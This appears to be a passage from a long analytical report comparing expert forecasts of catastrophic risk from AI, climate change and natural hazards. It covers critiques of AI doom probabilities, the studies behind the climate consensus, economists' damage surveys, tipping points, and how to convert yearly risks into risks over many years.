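People who underestimated AI's abilities did not necessarily underestimate its danger. An estimate of catastrophe by 2100 combines the chance that very capable AI arrives in time with the chance that it then does terrible harm. The news of 2025 and 2026 bears mostly on whether and when such AI arrives. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had already put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at 90%. If they had been certain of it and changed nothing else, their estimate of catastrophe would have risen from 0.12% to about 0.13%.

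Faster progress can also add to the danger by leaving less time to prepare and more years before 2100 in which something can go wrong. The LEAP panel's median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who shares that view and has watched AI progress over the past 18 months has good reason to move towards the higher figure. The tournament's superforecasters thought speed mattered too, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction was only 1% even if AGI arrives by 2070.

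The sceptics' date of 2450 is a more serious weakness. Much of their confidence about this century depends on AI taking centuries to displace humans as the main force in the world. They have repeatedly predicted milestones years too late, and this date may be much too late as well. If most of the 30% probability they spread over 1,000 years belonged before 2100, they would largely agree with the concerned group.

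However, AI would need more than high scores in mathematics to displace humanity, and forecasters have not consistently underestimated how soon it would affect the wider world. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power, research output and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

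The participants in the adversarial collaboration had considered in advance what would change their views. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, progress in many AI capabilities would not have swayed either side much, but the sceptics said they would take it seriously if an AI behaved dangerously.

### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has an adequate basis for any figure. If they are right, debates and track records may not be good reasons to trust the forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to such forecasts as an academic activity, but they do object to governments using them, because a state that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10% does not provide one. They give the example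 of a ban on releasing powerful AI models for anyone to download, which would burden companies and users to prevent a speculative danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. The most common is induction from past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by 20%. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low chance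 of extinction, but that this estimate would apply only to today's systems, not to the future ones people fear.

A theory can support forecasts of events that have no direct precedent. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can use physics to relate an asteroid's size to how often it strikes and how much damage it does. Nuclear tests help them estimate how much dust an impact would need to throw up to ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain than the physics of asteroid impacts, and it doesn't address whether people could control AGI.

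That leaves subjective judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of answers in the 2022 tournament, which they consider the best exercise of its kind. A quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. Three-quarters of superforecasters said 1% or less. The written explanations contained no quantitative models and were mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent machines.

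Even a good track record would not show that these judgements are reliable, they argue, because ordinary scoring barely penalises errors about rare events. They imagine a forecaster, F, who always gives the true probability of an event, and another, G, who does the same but never goes below 1%. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, G is wrong on one question in a hundred, by at most one percentage point. The logarithmic scoring rule rewards people according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under this rule, F's average advantage is around ε², where ε is G's minimum answer, here 0.01. Luck changes the scores by much more than this, so the number of questions needed to show that F is better grows as 1/ε⁴, which is about 100 million. Under the Brier score, which uses squared errors, it grows as 1/ε⁶, or about a trillion.

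A habit of exaggerating small risks could be detected with enough questions about rare events, although Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that it never could. In their example, two forecasters, F and G, answer different questions, very few of which concern rare events. If both answered the same thousand or so questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, F, who does not exaggerate, would very probably score better under the logarithmic rule. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about induction is a harder problem, because someone who can estimate the chance of death by lightning may have no special insight into the chance of extinction by AI.

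Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that most errors in these forecasts are overestimates. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule also discourages very low estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. For long-range questions, the tournament instead rewarded people for predicting each other's answers. Now that the medians are public, a future participant could score well by staying close to them, and the estimates might converge without anyone learning anything about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor mention reasons to expect underestimates too, but set these aside because they think people who want restrictions bear the burden of proof.

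### From 5% to one in 15 million

The best evidence that something is wrong with the numbers comes from a survey of the public, done as part of the tournament project. Karger told Rodriguez that the institute asked several hundred people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Their median estimates were 5% from any cause and 2% from AI, between the experts' figures and the superforecasters'.

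The institute then showed the same people the known probabilities of eight or ten rare events, such as death by lightning (about one in 300,000). Their median estimate fell to one in 15 million for extinction from any cause and one in 30 million for extinction from AI. The AI estimate was 600,000 times lower than before, although nobody had told them anything about AI.

The public may have meant "very unlikely" but not known how to write it as a percentage. Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who told an interviewer that she was an optimist and put the chance at about 15%. Alternatively, the examples may have created the low answers. When the institute removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left, perhaps to say that the risk was as low as the form allowed.

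The lower answer, one in 15 million, is not obviously better. It is about 650 times smaller than the superforecasters' median for extinction from asteroids and other natural hazards alone. The examples changed people's estimates more than they changed the relative size of the risks. AI's figure was 40% of the figure for all causes before people saw the examples and 50% afterwards. This is some support for paying more attention to how forecasters rank the risks than to the percentages they give.

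The effect on experts is unknown. In 2024 Karger said that the Forecasting Research Institute had not repeated the experiment with experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect in both groups, reasoning that most experts already had settled views and that superforecasters are more used to odds and percentages. Grace and colleagues cite the experiment as a warning about their own survey, but still think researchers' guesses should be considered alongside trends in computing, economic analysis and the views of skilled forecasters.

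Karger hopes people can learn to estimate small probabilities better. He and his colleagues have begun to test methods on questions whose answers they know, such as how many people die from bee stings. Rodriguez tried one during the interview. She first guessed that a given American's chance of dying this way was below one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. One good guess doesn't prove that the method works, but it shows that examples of rare events can raise an estimate as well as lower it.

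### Replies to the critics

Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they say that estimates of catastrophic AI risk are too poorly supported to justify coercion. Some replies mostly miss this argument and defend giving a probability to something that has never happened. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, accuses them of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and needs no record of past cases.

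*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at Metaculus, argues that nobody can avoid forecasting, since even calling a risk "negligible" is a vague forecast. Numbers also make it possible to track how opinion changes. Metaculus users put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February. Over the same weeks, articles in Foreign Policy and Al Jazeera predicted that Russia probably or certainly would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This example is favourable to forecasting because events settled the question within weeks, and no forecaster will get that kind of feedback on extinction.

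An example in the same post also unintentionally shows how numbers can expose mistakes. In it, someone puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million, gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-assisted cyberattack, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of coming to believe in a one-in-a-thousand risk already makes the present risk at least one in 100,000. Nobody could have spotted the mistake if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worrying" instead. But if someone who works on forecasting for a living can make this mistake, the critics have reason to be nervous about politicians using small probabilities.

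Another objection, from a reader of the original essay, is that uncertainty also weakens the case against restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk, but if nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how they can know what would increase it. They recommend policies that do some good even if the danger is negligible, and the reader asks why governments should not also want policies that work if the danger is high. Leaving AI unrestricted is not a neutral default, because that choice also depends on a guess about how large the risk is.

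Another reader thought the question itself was flawed. An estimate of the danger from an asteroid can leave out efforts to deflect it, which gives policymakers a baseline for deciding whether to fund those efforts. AI has no such baseline, because companies try to make their products controllable in the ordinary course of business. A forecast "without safety work" therefore describes a world that will never exist. If a forecast includes that work, a low figure might mean either that the danger is small or that people will work hard to prevent it.

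Several writers therefore suggest relying less on the probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert judgement may be the best evidence available, but argues that risk analysts can express uncertainty in ways other than a single probability. A researcher whose method appears in the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter suggests first working out how high the risk would have to be for a given policy to be worthwhile. The exact estimate then matters only if it is near that threshold.

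Both sides in the adversarial collaboration may already give estimates high enough to justify some of the same policies. One of the sceptics wrote that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity should lead to the same response as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high".

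## What climate scientists agree on, and how likely they think catastrophe is

Climate scientists agree on the cause of climate change but are less sure how much the world will warm. Researchers have rarely asked them how likely a global catastrophe is.

People often confuse what climate scientists agree on with how likely they think catastrophe is. In 2013 President Obama tweeted, "Ninety-seven percent of scientists agree: #climatechange is real, man-made and dangerous." In *Consensus, or Not?* (2024), the climatologist Judith Curry recounts that the tweet linked to a study of almost 12,000 abstracts of climate papers. The study counted how many abstracts accepted that people are causing global warming, not how many called warming dangerous.

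### Counting papers

In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land, according to Monash Lens' *The scientific consensus on climate change gets even stronger*. An earlier IPCC report had named human influence as the dominant cause of warming since the mid-20th century. It matters which claim a study tests, because a scientist could accept that people have contributed to warming but doubt that they caused most of it.

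In 2004, the historian of science Naomi Oreskes carried out one of the first counts of papers that accept or reject human-caused warming. She found none that rejected it among 928 papers published between 1993 and 2003, according to *Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016), a review of such studies.

The study in Obama's tweet, *Quantifying the Consensus on Anthropogenic Global Warming in the Scientific Literature* (Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues, 2013), was much larger, covering 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011. Volunteers from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against mainstream climate science, sorted the abstracts by their stated or implied position on the cause of warming. Two people rated each abstract without seeing the authors' names or the journal. They initially disagreed on a third of the ratings about the cause, and on 16% after comparing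 their ratings. Another person settled the remaining disagreements.

Of the abstracts, 66.4% took no position on the cause, 32.6% endorsed human causes, 0.7% rejected them and 0.3% called the cause uncertain. The famous 97% figure excludes the abstracts that took no position. Among the 4,014 that remained, 97.1% endorsed human causes.

The team also invited 8,547 authors to rate their own papers based on the full text, and 14% replied, about the same rate as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Among the papers that their authors rated as taking a position, 97.2% endorsed the view that humans are causing global warming. The authors also said that more than half of the papers whose abstracts had seemed neutral or undecided endorsed this view.

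In *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change*, Lynas, Houlton and Perry (2021) updated the count. They drew 3,000 papers at random from 88,125 that had been added to a research database between 2012 and November 2020. They set aside 282 that dealt with education, public opinion and similar subjects, and found that four of the remaining 2,718 were sceptical. They then used software to search all 88,125 papers for words typical of older sceptical papers, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and read the 1,000 likeliest candidates, which brought the number of sceptical papers to 31.

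### Papers that take no position

The economist Richard Tol (2016), in *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, criticised the 2013 study for leaving many abstracts unaccounted for and for not testing whether some volunteers rated differently from others. Tol did not deny that a consensus exists, and wrote that the study would be the best estimate of it if these problems were resolved. But in one analysis he counted papers that took no position as not endorsing human causes, which reduced the estimated consensus to less than 35%.

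The table applies three possible rules to both collections of papers. Some of the percentages come from the published counts by simple division.

| How to treat papers that take no position | Papers from 1991–2011 | Papers from 2012–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as not agreeing | 32.6% | 31.1% |
| Leave them out | 97.1% | 99.5% |
| Count them as agreeing | 99.0% | 99.85% |

The first rule gives absurd results in other fields, because scientists stop stating a claim once nobody disputes it. Cook, Oreskes and colleagues point out that hardly any geologists now write in their papers that the continents move, so the rule would find no consensus on plate tectonics.

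Lynas and colleagues prefer to count silence as agreement. They think it very unlikely that researchers who doubted human-caused warming would keep publishing studies of its effects without ever mentioning their doubt. This argument is persuasive for papers about effects, but less so for a paper on how to measure ice with radar. The rule would also produce a consensus on almost any claim that authors rarely discuss. For example, few machine-learning papers mention human extinction, so the rule would produce a near-unanimous consensus that AI will cause it and an equally strong one that it won't.

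Leaving out the papers that take no position is the safest choice, and agreement among the rest is still overwhelming. But the abstracts mostly support the weaker claim that people are causing warming, not that they are the main cause. Of the 892 that endorsed human causes in the newer sample of 3,000, only 19 said explicitly that people are the main cause. The rest said that people are causing warming without saying how much, or implied it, for instance by treating emissions cuts as a remedy.

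### Asking scientists

Researchers can use surveys to ask scientists directly about the stronger claim. Cook, Oreskes and colleagues describe several such surveys, including one of Earth scientists by Peter Doran and Maggie Zimmerman, one of members of the American Meteorological Society, and one by Bart Verheggen and colleagues, who made a special effort to include critics of mainstream climate science. For the most recent, *Consensus revisited* (2021), Myers, Doran and colleagues invited 10,929 geoscientists at universities and research institutions and received 2,780 responses.

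| Survey | Claim | Climate researchers asked | Share agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doran and Zimmerman, 2009 | Human activity is a significant factor in changing temperatures | 77 | 97% |
| American Meteorological Society, 2013 | People have contributed to warming over 150 years | 124 | 93% |
| American Meteorological Society, 2013 | Warming over 150 years is mostly human-caused | 124 | 78% |
| Verheggen and colleagues, 2012 | Greenhouse gases from human activity caused over half of recent warming | 623 | 89% |
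| Myers and colleagues, 2021 | Warming is mostly due to human activity | 153 | 98.7% |

Agreement depends on the wording. Among the meteorological society's climate specialists, it was 15 percentage points lower for "mostly" than for "contributed", and another 10% of them thought human and natural causes equally important. Even so, a large majority accepted the stronger claim in each of the three surveys in the table that asked about it. Agreement has also grown since 1991, when only 67% of the 97 global warming researchers in a Gallup poll thought that human-caused greenhouse warming was already happening.

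Three-quarters of the geoscientists whom Myers and colleagues invited did not respond, so non-response bias could affect this survey, as it could the AI surveys. But climate researchers can check their surveys against thousands of published papers, which don't depend on anyone responding to a survey. Nobody has a comparable check on the 5% estimate from AI Impacts.

Agreement also rises with expertise. In the Myers survey, it ranged from 91% to 100%, depending on how strict the definition of an expert was. All of the experts who had published at least 20 climate papers in five years said that people are causing most of the warming. Selection could explain some of this agreement, since doubters may find it hard to publish or may leave the field. The same problem affects surveys of AI safety specialists, but it matters less here because the less specialised groups largely agree as well.

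### A manufactured consensus?

In *Climate change*, Curry (2012), who worked at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that the IPCC has manufactured the consensus. She notes that nobody bothers to discuss a consensus that the Earth orbits the Sun. The IPCC set out to reach agreement because governments wanted a firm basis for policy. She thinks people who are trying to agree tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe, and that as more colleagues join in, each scientist relies more on the others' opinions and less on the evidence. If so, a hundred scientists who agree may provide little more information than ten.

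She adds that winning the scientific argument helps in the political one, which gives people a reason to defend the consensus and dismiss critics as "deniers". She would prefer the IPCC to report disagreement and ignorance openly, and governments to choose policies that work reasonably well across many possible outcomes.

The argument over whether the climate consensus was manufactured is mainly about how much weight the IPCC's agreement deserves. *No consensus on consensus part II* (2012), a post on Curry's blog Climate Etc., credits the idea of a manufactured consensus to a 2011 paper by Goodwin and accepts that it does not necessarily make the IPCC's conclusions wrong.

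Counts of research papers partly answer the criticism of the climate consensus. Curry distinguishes a scientific consensus, a stable set of ideas that organises research, from a joint statement that scientists produce at a government's request. The IPCC's reports are joint statements, but the papers counted in these studies were not negotiated as a shared text. Cook, Oreskes and colleagues also cite a study by Shwed and Bearman, who analysed only the citations between papers. They found a consensus forming in the early 1990s, before the IPCC first concluded, in 1995, that there was a discernible human influence on the climate.

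Counting papers cannot rule out a bias shared by the whole field, because the papers would reflect it too. But it is not obvious whether such a bias would lead scientists to overstate or understate climate change. Curry (2019), in *Re-evaluating the manufacture of the climate consensus*, discusses a book by Michael Oppenheimer, Oreskes and others that also criticises the search for consensus. They have written that scientists have been underestimating the rate of climate change. If they are right, the pressure to agree has made the official reports too mild.

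Temperatures have also kept rising. If they had stopped, that could have shown that climate scientists settled on greenhouse gases as the cause too early. The University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster* puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and projects that it will pass 1.5°C in about four years.

The dispute reached US policy in July 2025, when the Department of Energy released a report by five authors. In a foreword reproduced by Curry (2025), one of the five, the energy secretary says that media coverage leaves many people with an exaggerated or incomplete view of climate change. More than 85 scientists wrote a 450-page response, according to Kaplan (2025) in *Climate Experts’ Review U.S. DOE Climate Working Group Report*. The Environmental Protection Agency had already used the report in reconsidering its 2009 finding that climate change endangers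 health and welfare.

Dessler and Kopp (2025), in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report*, write that the evidence for human-caused warming and its dangers has grown stronger since 2009, and that the DOE report failed to represent it adequately. Climate Etc.'s *DOE Climate Assessment Report* (2025) dismisses much of the reaction as "whining and posturing" and complains of very little serious criticism. The 97% consensus figure is the wrong one to cite in this dispute, because it measures agreement that humans are causing warming, and the EPA's 2009 finding was also about danger.

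### How much the world will warm

Future warming depends heavily on future emissions, and the IPCC does not say how likely each of its emissions scenarios is. Three surveys have asked IPCC report authors for their personal views. *Top Climate Scientists Are Skeptical That Nations Will Rein in Global Warming* (Scientific American, 2021) describes one by the journal Nature. *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (Wynes, Davis and colleagues, 2024) reports one from late 2022, and Common Dreams (2024) summarises one by the Guardian.

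| Survey of IPCC authors | Contacted | Replied | Expectation of at least 3°C by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature, 2021 | 233 | 92 | 60% expect it |
| Wynes and colleagues, 2022 | 909 | 211 | 58% give it at least an even chance |
| The Guardian, 2024 | 843 | 383 | Nearly half expect it |

In the Wynes survey, the median estimate of peak warming by 2100 was 2.7°C above pre-industrial levels, and 86% of respondents expected more than 2°C, the upper end of the Paris Agreement's goal. In the Guardian's poll, 77% expected at least 2.5°C and only 6% thought warming would be limited to 1.5°C. No newer survey of IPCC authors seems to have appeared.

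The median of 2.7°C matches an independent projection of warming under current policies. That projection falls to 2.1°C if countries meet all their pledges and targets. Most authors therefore seem to expect governments to keep roughly their current policies, though some may think the climate will respond more strongly than it does in models.

Katharine Hayhoe, a climate scientist at Texas Tech University, said of the Guardian's results that future temperatures are uncertain because they depend on what people decide to do, and that climate scientists are not experts in that. She is mostly right. In the IPCC's 2021 report, the best estimate of warming late this century is 1.4°C if emissions are very low and 4.4°C if they are very high. But even for a single middling path of emissions, the report gives a very likely range of 2.1°C to 3.5°C, because scientists do not know exactly how sensitive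 the climate is to greenhouse gases.

Climate scientists who forecast the temperature in 2100 are therefore partly forecasting politics, much as AI researchers who forecast extinction are partly forecasting how governments and companies will behave. But physics sets firmer limits on the climate forecasts. Wynes and colleagues note that the very high emissions path now looks implausible, and almost all of their survey respondents stayed within or near the range that models produce, though one predicted 10°C of warming.

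### Inconsistent answers from climate experts

Like AI researchers, the authors surveyed by Wynes and colleagues gave contradictory answers. Their median estimate was that the world would reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions, meaning that people remove as much as they emit, in 2075. In the IPCC's scenarios, warming generally stays below 2°C when net zero comes that early, yet most of the authors expected more than 2°C.

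Wynes and colleagues suggest several explanations. Respondents may think the models underestimate warming, or that emissions before 2075 will be higher than the scenarios assume. Some may not know how the dates relate to the temperatures, especially if they work in fields such as ancient climates or city planning. People may also answer more hopefully when a question is about something good, such as reaching net zero, than when it is about something bad. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave similarly puzzling answers when they predicted that all occupations would be automated decades later than all tasks.

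The team also asked each author to predict the others' average answer. The correlation between authors' own answers and their predictions ranged from 0.55 to 0.78. Authors with extreme views, whether optimistic or pessimistic, tended to believe their views were typical. The same tendency may explain why the most worried participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk.

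Answers differed less between fields than the team expected. The median estimate of the chance of reaching 3°C was 60% among authors who study the effects of warming and 40% among those who study how to reduce it. On the other three questions, the differences between fields could have been due to chance.

### Lost income

In Nature's survey, 88% of the authors called global warming a crisis, and nearly as many expected to see catastrophic impacts from it in their lifetimes. The second figure is a share of people rather than a probability of catastrophe, so it can't be compared directly with the 5% from AI researchers to judge which group is more pessimistic. Respondents could also have had in mind anything from ruined coral reefs to famines that kill millions, so their answers don't show whether they expect a tenth of humanity to die.

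Economists have asked experts for probabilities, usually of a large loss of income. For *Expert opinion on climate change* (1994), an early example, Nordhaus interviewed 19 social and natural scientists at length and asked how likely climate change was to cause a lasting loss of about a quarter of the world's income. The answers differed enormously, especially between mainstream economists and natural scientists, who were much more worried.

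Natural scientists may know better how badly warming could damage an ecosystem, while economists may know better how easily people could replace what it provided. Averaging their answers would hide this difference in expertise, and 19 people are too few to represent either profession.

In 2015, the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University surveyed many more economists. They expected warming of 3°C by 2090 to reduce world output by roughly 10%, and put the chance of a "catastrophic" loss, defined as 25% or more, at above 20%. In a larger follow-up (Institute for Policy Integrity, 2021), economists again expected major losses. They also expected warming to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and widely agreed that the benefits of reaching net zero by mid-century would probably justify the costs.

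A 20% chance of catastrophe is four times the median that AI researchers gave for extinction or disempowerment, but the outcomes are hardly comparable. If the world economy grew by 2% a year from 2015 to 2090 without climate change, it would end up about 4.4 times as large. Losing a quarter of that would still leave it 3.3 times as large as in 2015. That loss would be enormous, and the average could conceal famine in the poorest countries, but a 20% chance of it does not imply that anyone expects civilisation to collapse.

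Robert Pindyck of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also surveyed experts, because he distrusts the computer models economists normally use to estimate climate damage. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2016), he asked them how likely various economic outcomes were, including extreme ones such as a fall in GDP of 20% or more, but not what would cause the loss. He also asked how far the world would have to cut emissions to avoid an extreme outcome.

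Pindyck divided the value of the damage that the emissions cuts would prevent by the tonnes of carbon dioxide cut. For example, if cutting a trillion tonnes prevented expected damage worth $100 trillion today, the average harm would be $100 a tonne. His experts' answers varied widely but implied $200 a tonne or more. After he removed the most extreme answers and kept only experts who were confident in theirs, the figure fell to between $80 and $100.

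Pindyck's questions, like the AI Impacts extinction questions that Tim van Erven criticised, did not specify how the disaster would happen. This lets experts include routes to disaster that no model covers, but it also means nobody can check whether their reasons are good. Pindyck did ask about GDP, so respondents at least knew what they were predicting.

### Tipping points

Some of the worst climate outcomes would involve tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes greatly and may not change back. In 2009, Elmar Kriegler and colleagues published probability ranges from 43 scientists for five such changes: a major weakening or reorganisation of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, the loss of the Greenland ice sheet, the loss of the West Antarctic ice sheet, the dieback of the Amazon rainforest, and a shift in the El Niño cycle.

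The team used the ranges to calculate a cautious lower limit for the chance of triggering at least one of the five. It was 16% if the world warms by 2°C to 4°C and 56% if it warms by more. This warming is measured from 2000, when the world had already warmed by well over half a degree, so the upper category begins at nearly 5°C above pre-industrial levels. That is much hotter than most IPCC authors expect by 2100.

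These forecasts are conditional, like the AI forecasts that assume rapid progress, and they give only the chance of triggering a change. An ice sheet that passes its threshold this century could take many centuries to melt. People living near today's coasts would suffer enormous losses, but they and their descendants would have time to move. A collapse of the Atlantic circulation could disrupt harvests much sooner. Kriegler's experts were not asked how many people any of these changes would kill.

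In 2021 Daniel Bressler estimated that higher temperatures would cause about 83 million extra deaths by 2100 if emissions stayed high and the world warmed by about 4°C. This would be one of the worst disasters in history, but far short of a global catastrophe, which would require about 800 million deaths within five years. Bressler's estimate leaves out deaths from some other effects of warming, such as wars, so it cannot rule out something worse.

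### Climate change as an extinction risk

In the 2022 paper "Climate Endgame", Luke Kemp and colleagues argued that researchers have dangerously neglected the worst possible outcomes of climate change. They pointed out that IPCC reports give less attention to warming of 3°C or more than its likelihood deserves. Few people study how such warming might lead to the collapse of societies. The paper called for research on how famine, extreme weather, conflict and disease could combine, and suggested that the IPCC write a special report on catastrophic climate change.

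Kemp and colleagues worried most about chains of events. A drought might ruin harvests in several major grain-producing countries, which could set off export bans, then unrest, then a war between states with nuclear weapons. Each step might be unlikely, but looking at each effect of warming separately would miss the combination. They did not estimate the probability of extinction, but argued that nobody knows enough to dismiss the possibility.

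Matthew Burgess and two colleagues replied that researchers have paid too much attention to some extreme scenarios, since a large share of studies of future impacts assume very high emissions that now look implausible. The two complaints are compatible, because a researcher can study crop yields at 5°C of warming in detail without asking whether governments would survive the shortages. More studies of very high emissions would therefore do little to address Kemp's concern.

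Many scientists who regard climate change as extremely serious doubt that it could end humanity. The climate scientist Michael Mann told Live Science in 2021 that there is no evidence for any climate scenario in which humans go extinct. One reason is that people live in very different climates and could survive in the cooler regions even if others became too hot. Mammals also flourished around 50 million years ago, when the Earth was more than 10°C warmer than today.

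Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 how hot the world would have to become before people could no longer cool themselves by sweating. At about 7°C of warming, some regions would at times be too hot and humid for anyone to survive outdoors. At 11°C or 12°C, this would be true of the places where most people live now. Later laboratory tests suggest that the human limit is lower than Sherwood and Huber assumed. Even so, large parts of the world would still be cool enough to live in at the 2.7°C of warming that the median IPCC author expects.

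None of this addresses Kemp's chains of events very well. How mammals fared 50 million years ago is weak evidence about the risks to societies that depend on international trade in grain and have nuclear weapons. If climate change helped to start a nuclear war, forecasters would also have to decide which risk to count it under, as they would with a pathogen designed by AI. Even if two experts agreed about everything that might happen, one who included such wars could give a climate estimate several times higher than one who counted only heat, hunger and floods.

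### The missing survey

No published survey of a broad sample of climate scientists appears to have covered the probability that climate change will cause human extinction or kill a tenth of humanity. The surveys of IPCC authors go no further than temperature, the surveys of economists go no further than GDP, and Kriegler's scientists considered physical changes. The 2022 tournament had no question on climate catastrophe, so the comparison relies on substitutes such as Toby Ord's personal estimate of a one in 1,000 chance of existential catastrophe from climate change.

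Climate researchers have not been asked how likely they think extinction is, so there is no figure to compare with the AI researchers' median of 5%. This limits any claim that experts consider AI more dangerous than climate change. Given the arguments above, climate researchers' median would probably be well below 5%, but this is a guess.

Climate scientists may also be less willing than AI researchers to estimate the chance of extinction. Two of the scientists Nature contacted objected that its poll was about opinions rather than science, even though it asked only about temperatures, policies and personal feelings. Climate scientists who did give an estimate would face the same difficulty as AI researchers, because the chance of extinction depends on food supplies, migration and war as well as on the climate.

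Researchers could easily survey climate scientists by taking AI Impacts' question about the next 100 years and replacing "future AI advances" with "climate change". The answers would help them interpret the AI results. Climate scientists have much better models than AI researchers do, and they generally doubt that warming could kill everyone. If they still gave a median of 5%, people would have good reason to suspect that specialists write down 5% for almost any disaster in their field. A median of 0.1% would suggest that experts can give very low numbers when they mean them, and that AI researchers who answer 5% are more worried than climate scientists are.

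## Nuclear war, pandemics and natural hazards

Researchers have asked specialists in nuclear weapons and biosecurity to estimate the probability of an event that kills a stated number of people, which climate scientists have not had to do. Researchers hardly need to ask about some natural hazards, because scientists can count past events. Estimates tend to agree only where there is a long record of such events.

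### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

Astronomers estimate that about 900 asteroids between 1 and 10 kilometres wide have orbits that bring them close to the Earth. Each has, on average, a little under a two-in-a-billion chance of hitting the planet in a given year. Multiplying the two figures gives about one impact every 600,000 years. Craters provide a separate check, especially on the Moon, where no wind or rain wears them away.

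In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the chance of such an asteroid impact at about one in 6,000 in an average century. For the next hundred years, the chance is only about one in 120,000, because astronomers have already found about 95% of these asteroids and none of those is on course to hit the Earth in that time. The remaining risk comes from the 5% they haven't found. People who accept the telescope data have little reason to disagree about the estimate.

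Counts of volcanic eruptions are less precise. Geologists have identified only a few super-eruptions, which throw out at least a trillion tonnes of rock and ash, in the past 100,000 years. Three in that time would suggest an average of one every 33,000 years, but with so few events the true rate could easily be anywhere from one every 11,000 years to one every 160,000. Geologists also miss eruptions whose deposits have eroded or lie buried. In 2018 Jonathan Rougier and colleagues corrected for these missed eruptions and estimated one super-eruption every 17,000 years, with a range from 5,200 to 48,000.

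These are rates of impacts and eruptions, most of which would not end humanity. People survived the eruption of Toba in Indonesia about 74,000 years ago. ÓhÉigeartaigh's limit of 1 in 870,000 a year for all natural causes together is based on how long the human genus has survived. At that rate, the genus would have had only about a 10% chance of lasting two million years, so the true rate is probably lower. One weakness of this argument is that anyone able to make it must belong to a species that survived, however high the risk was.

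### From one year to many

Risks from natural hazards are usually quoted as yearly rates, while most forecasts about AI run to 2100, so the yearly rates need converting before the two can be compared. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding it is 99% for one year, 0.99 × 0.99 (about 98%) for two years, and 0.99⁷⁴ (about 48%) for the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100. The chance that it happens at least once in those 74 years is therefore 1 − 0.99⁷⁴, or about 52%. Adding 1% for each year would give 74%, which is too high because it counts futures with several disasters more than once.

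A risk estimate covering several years can also be converted to a yearly one. If the chance over n years is P, the equivalent constant yearly risk is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). For example, a 20% chance over ten years is about 2.2% a year.

Assuming a constant yearly risk is often wrong, most obviously because dangers change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives the yearly risks implied by the forecasts of the tournament's 14 biological specialists. Their median probability of an engineered pathogen killing more than 1% of humanity was 1.22% by 2030, 8% by 2050 and 10.25% by 2100. This implies a risk of 0.18% a year until 2030, 0.35% a year until 2050, and only 0.05% a year after that. Applying the middle rate throughout would give about 24% by 2100, more than twice their forecast. The specialists may have expected much better defences after 2050, or answered for each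 deadline separately without noticing the yearly rates their answers implied.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk also lowers the chance of disaster over a longer period. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal probability. The average is 1%, but the chance of at least one disaster over 74 years is about 41%, compared with 52% if the yearly risk were known to be 1%. At the low rate there would probably be no disaster, and at the high rate many of the extra disasters would come after the first. Each year without a disaster also gives the forecaster some reason to favour the low rate.

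### The Lugar survey

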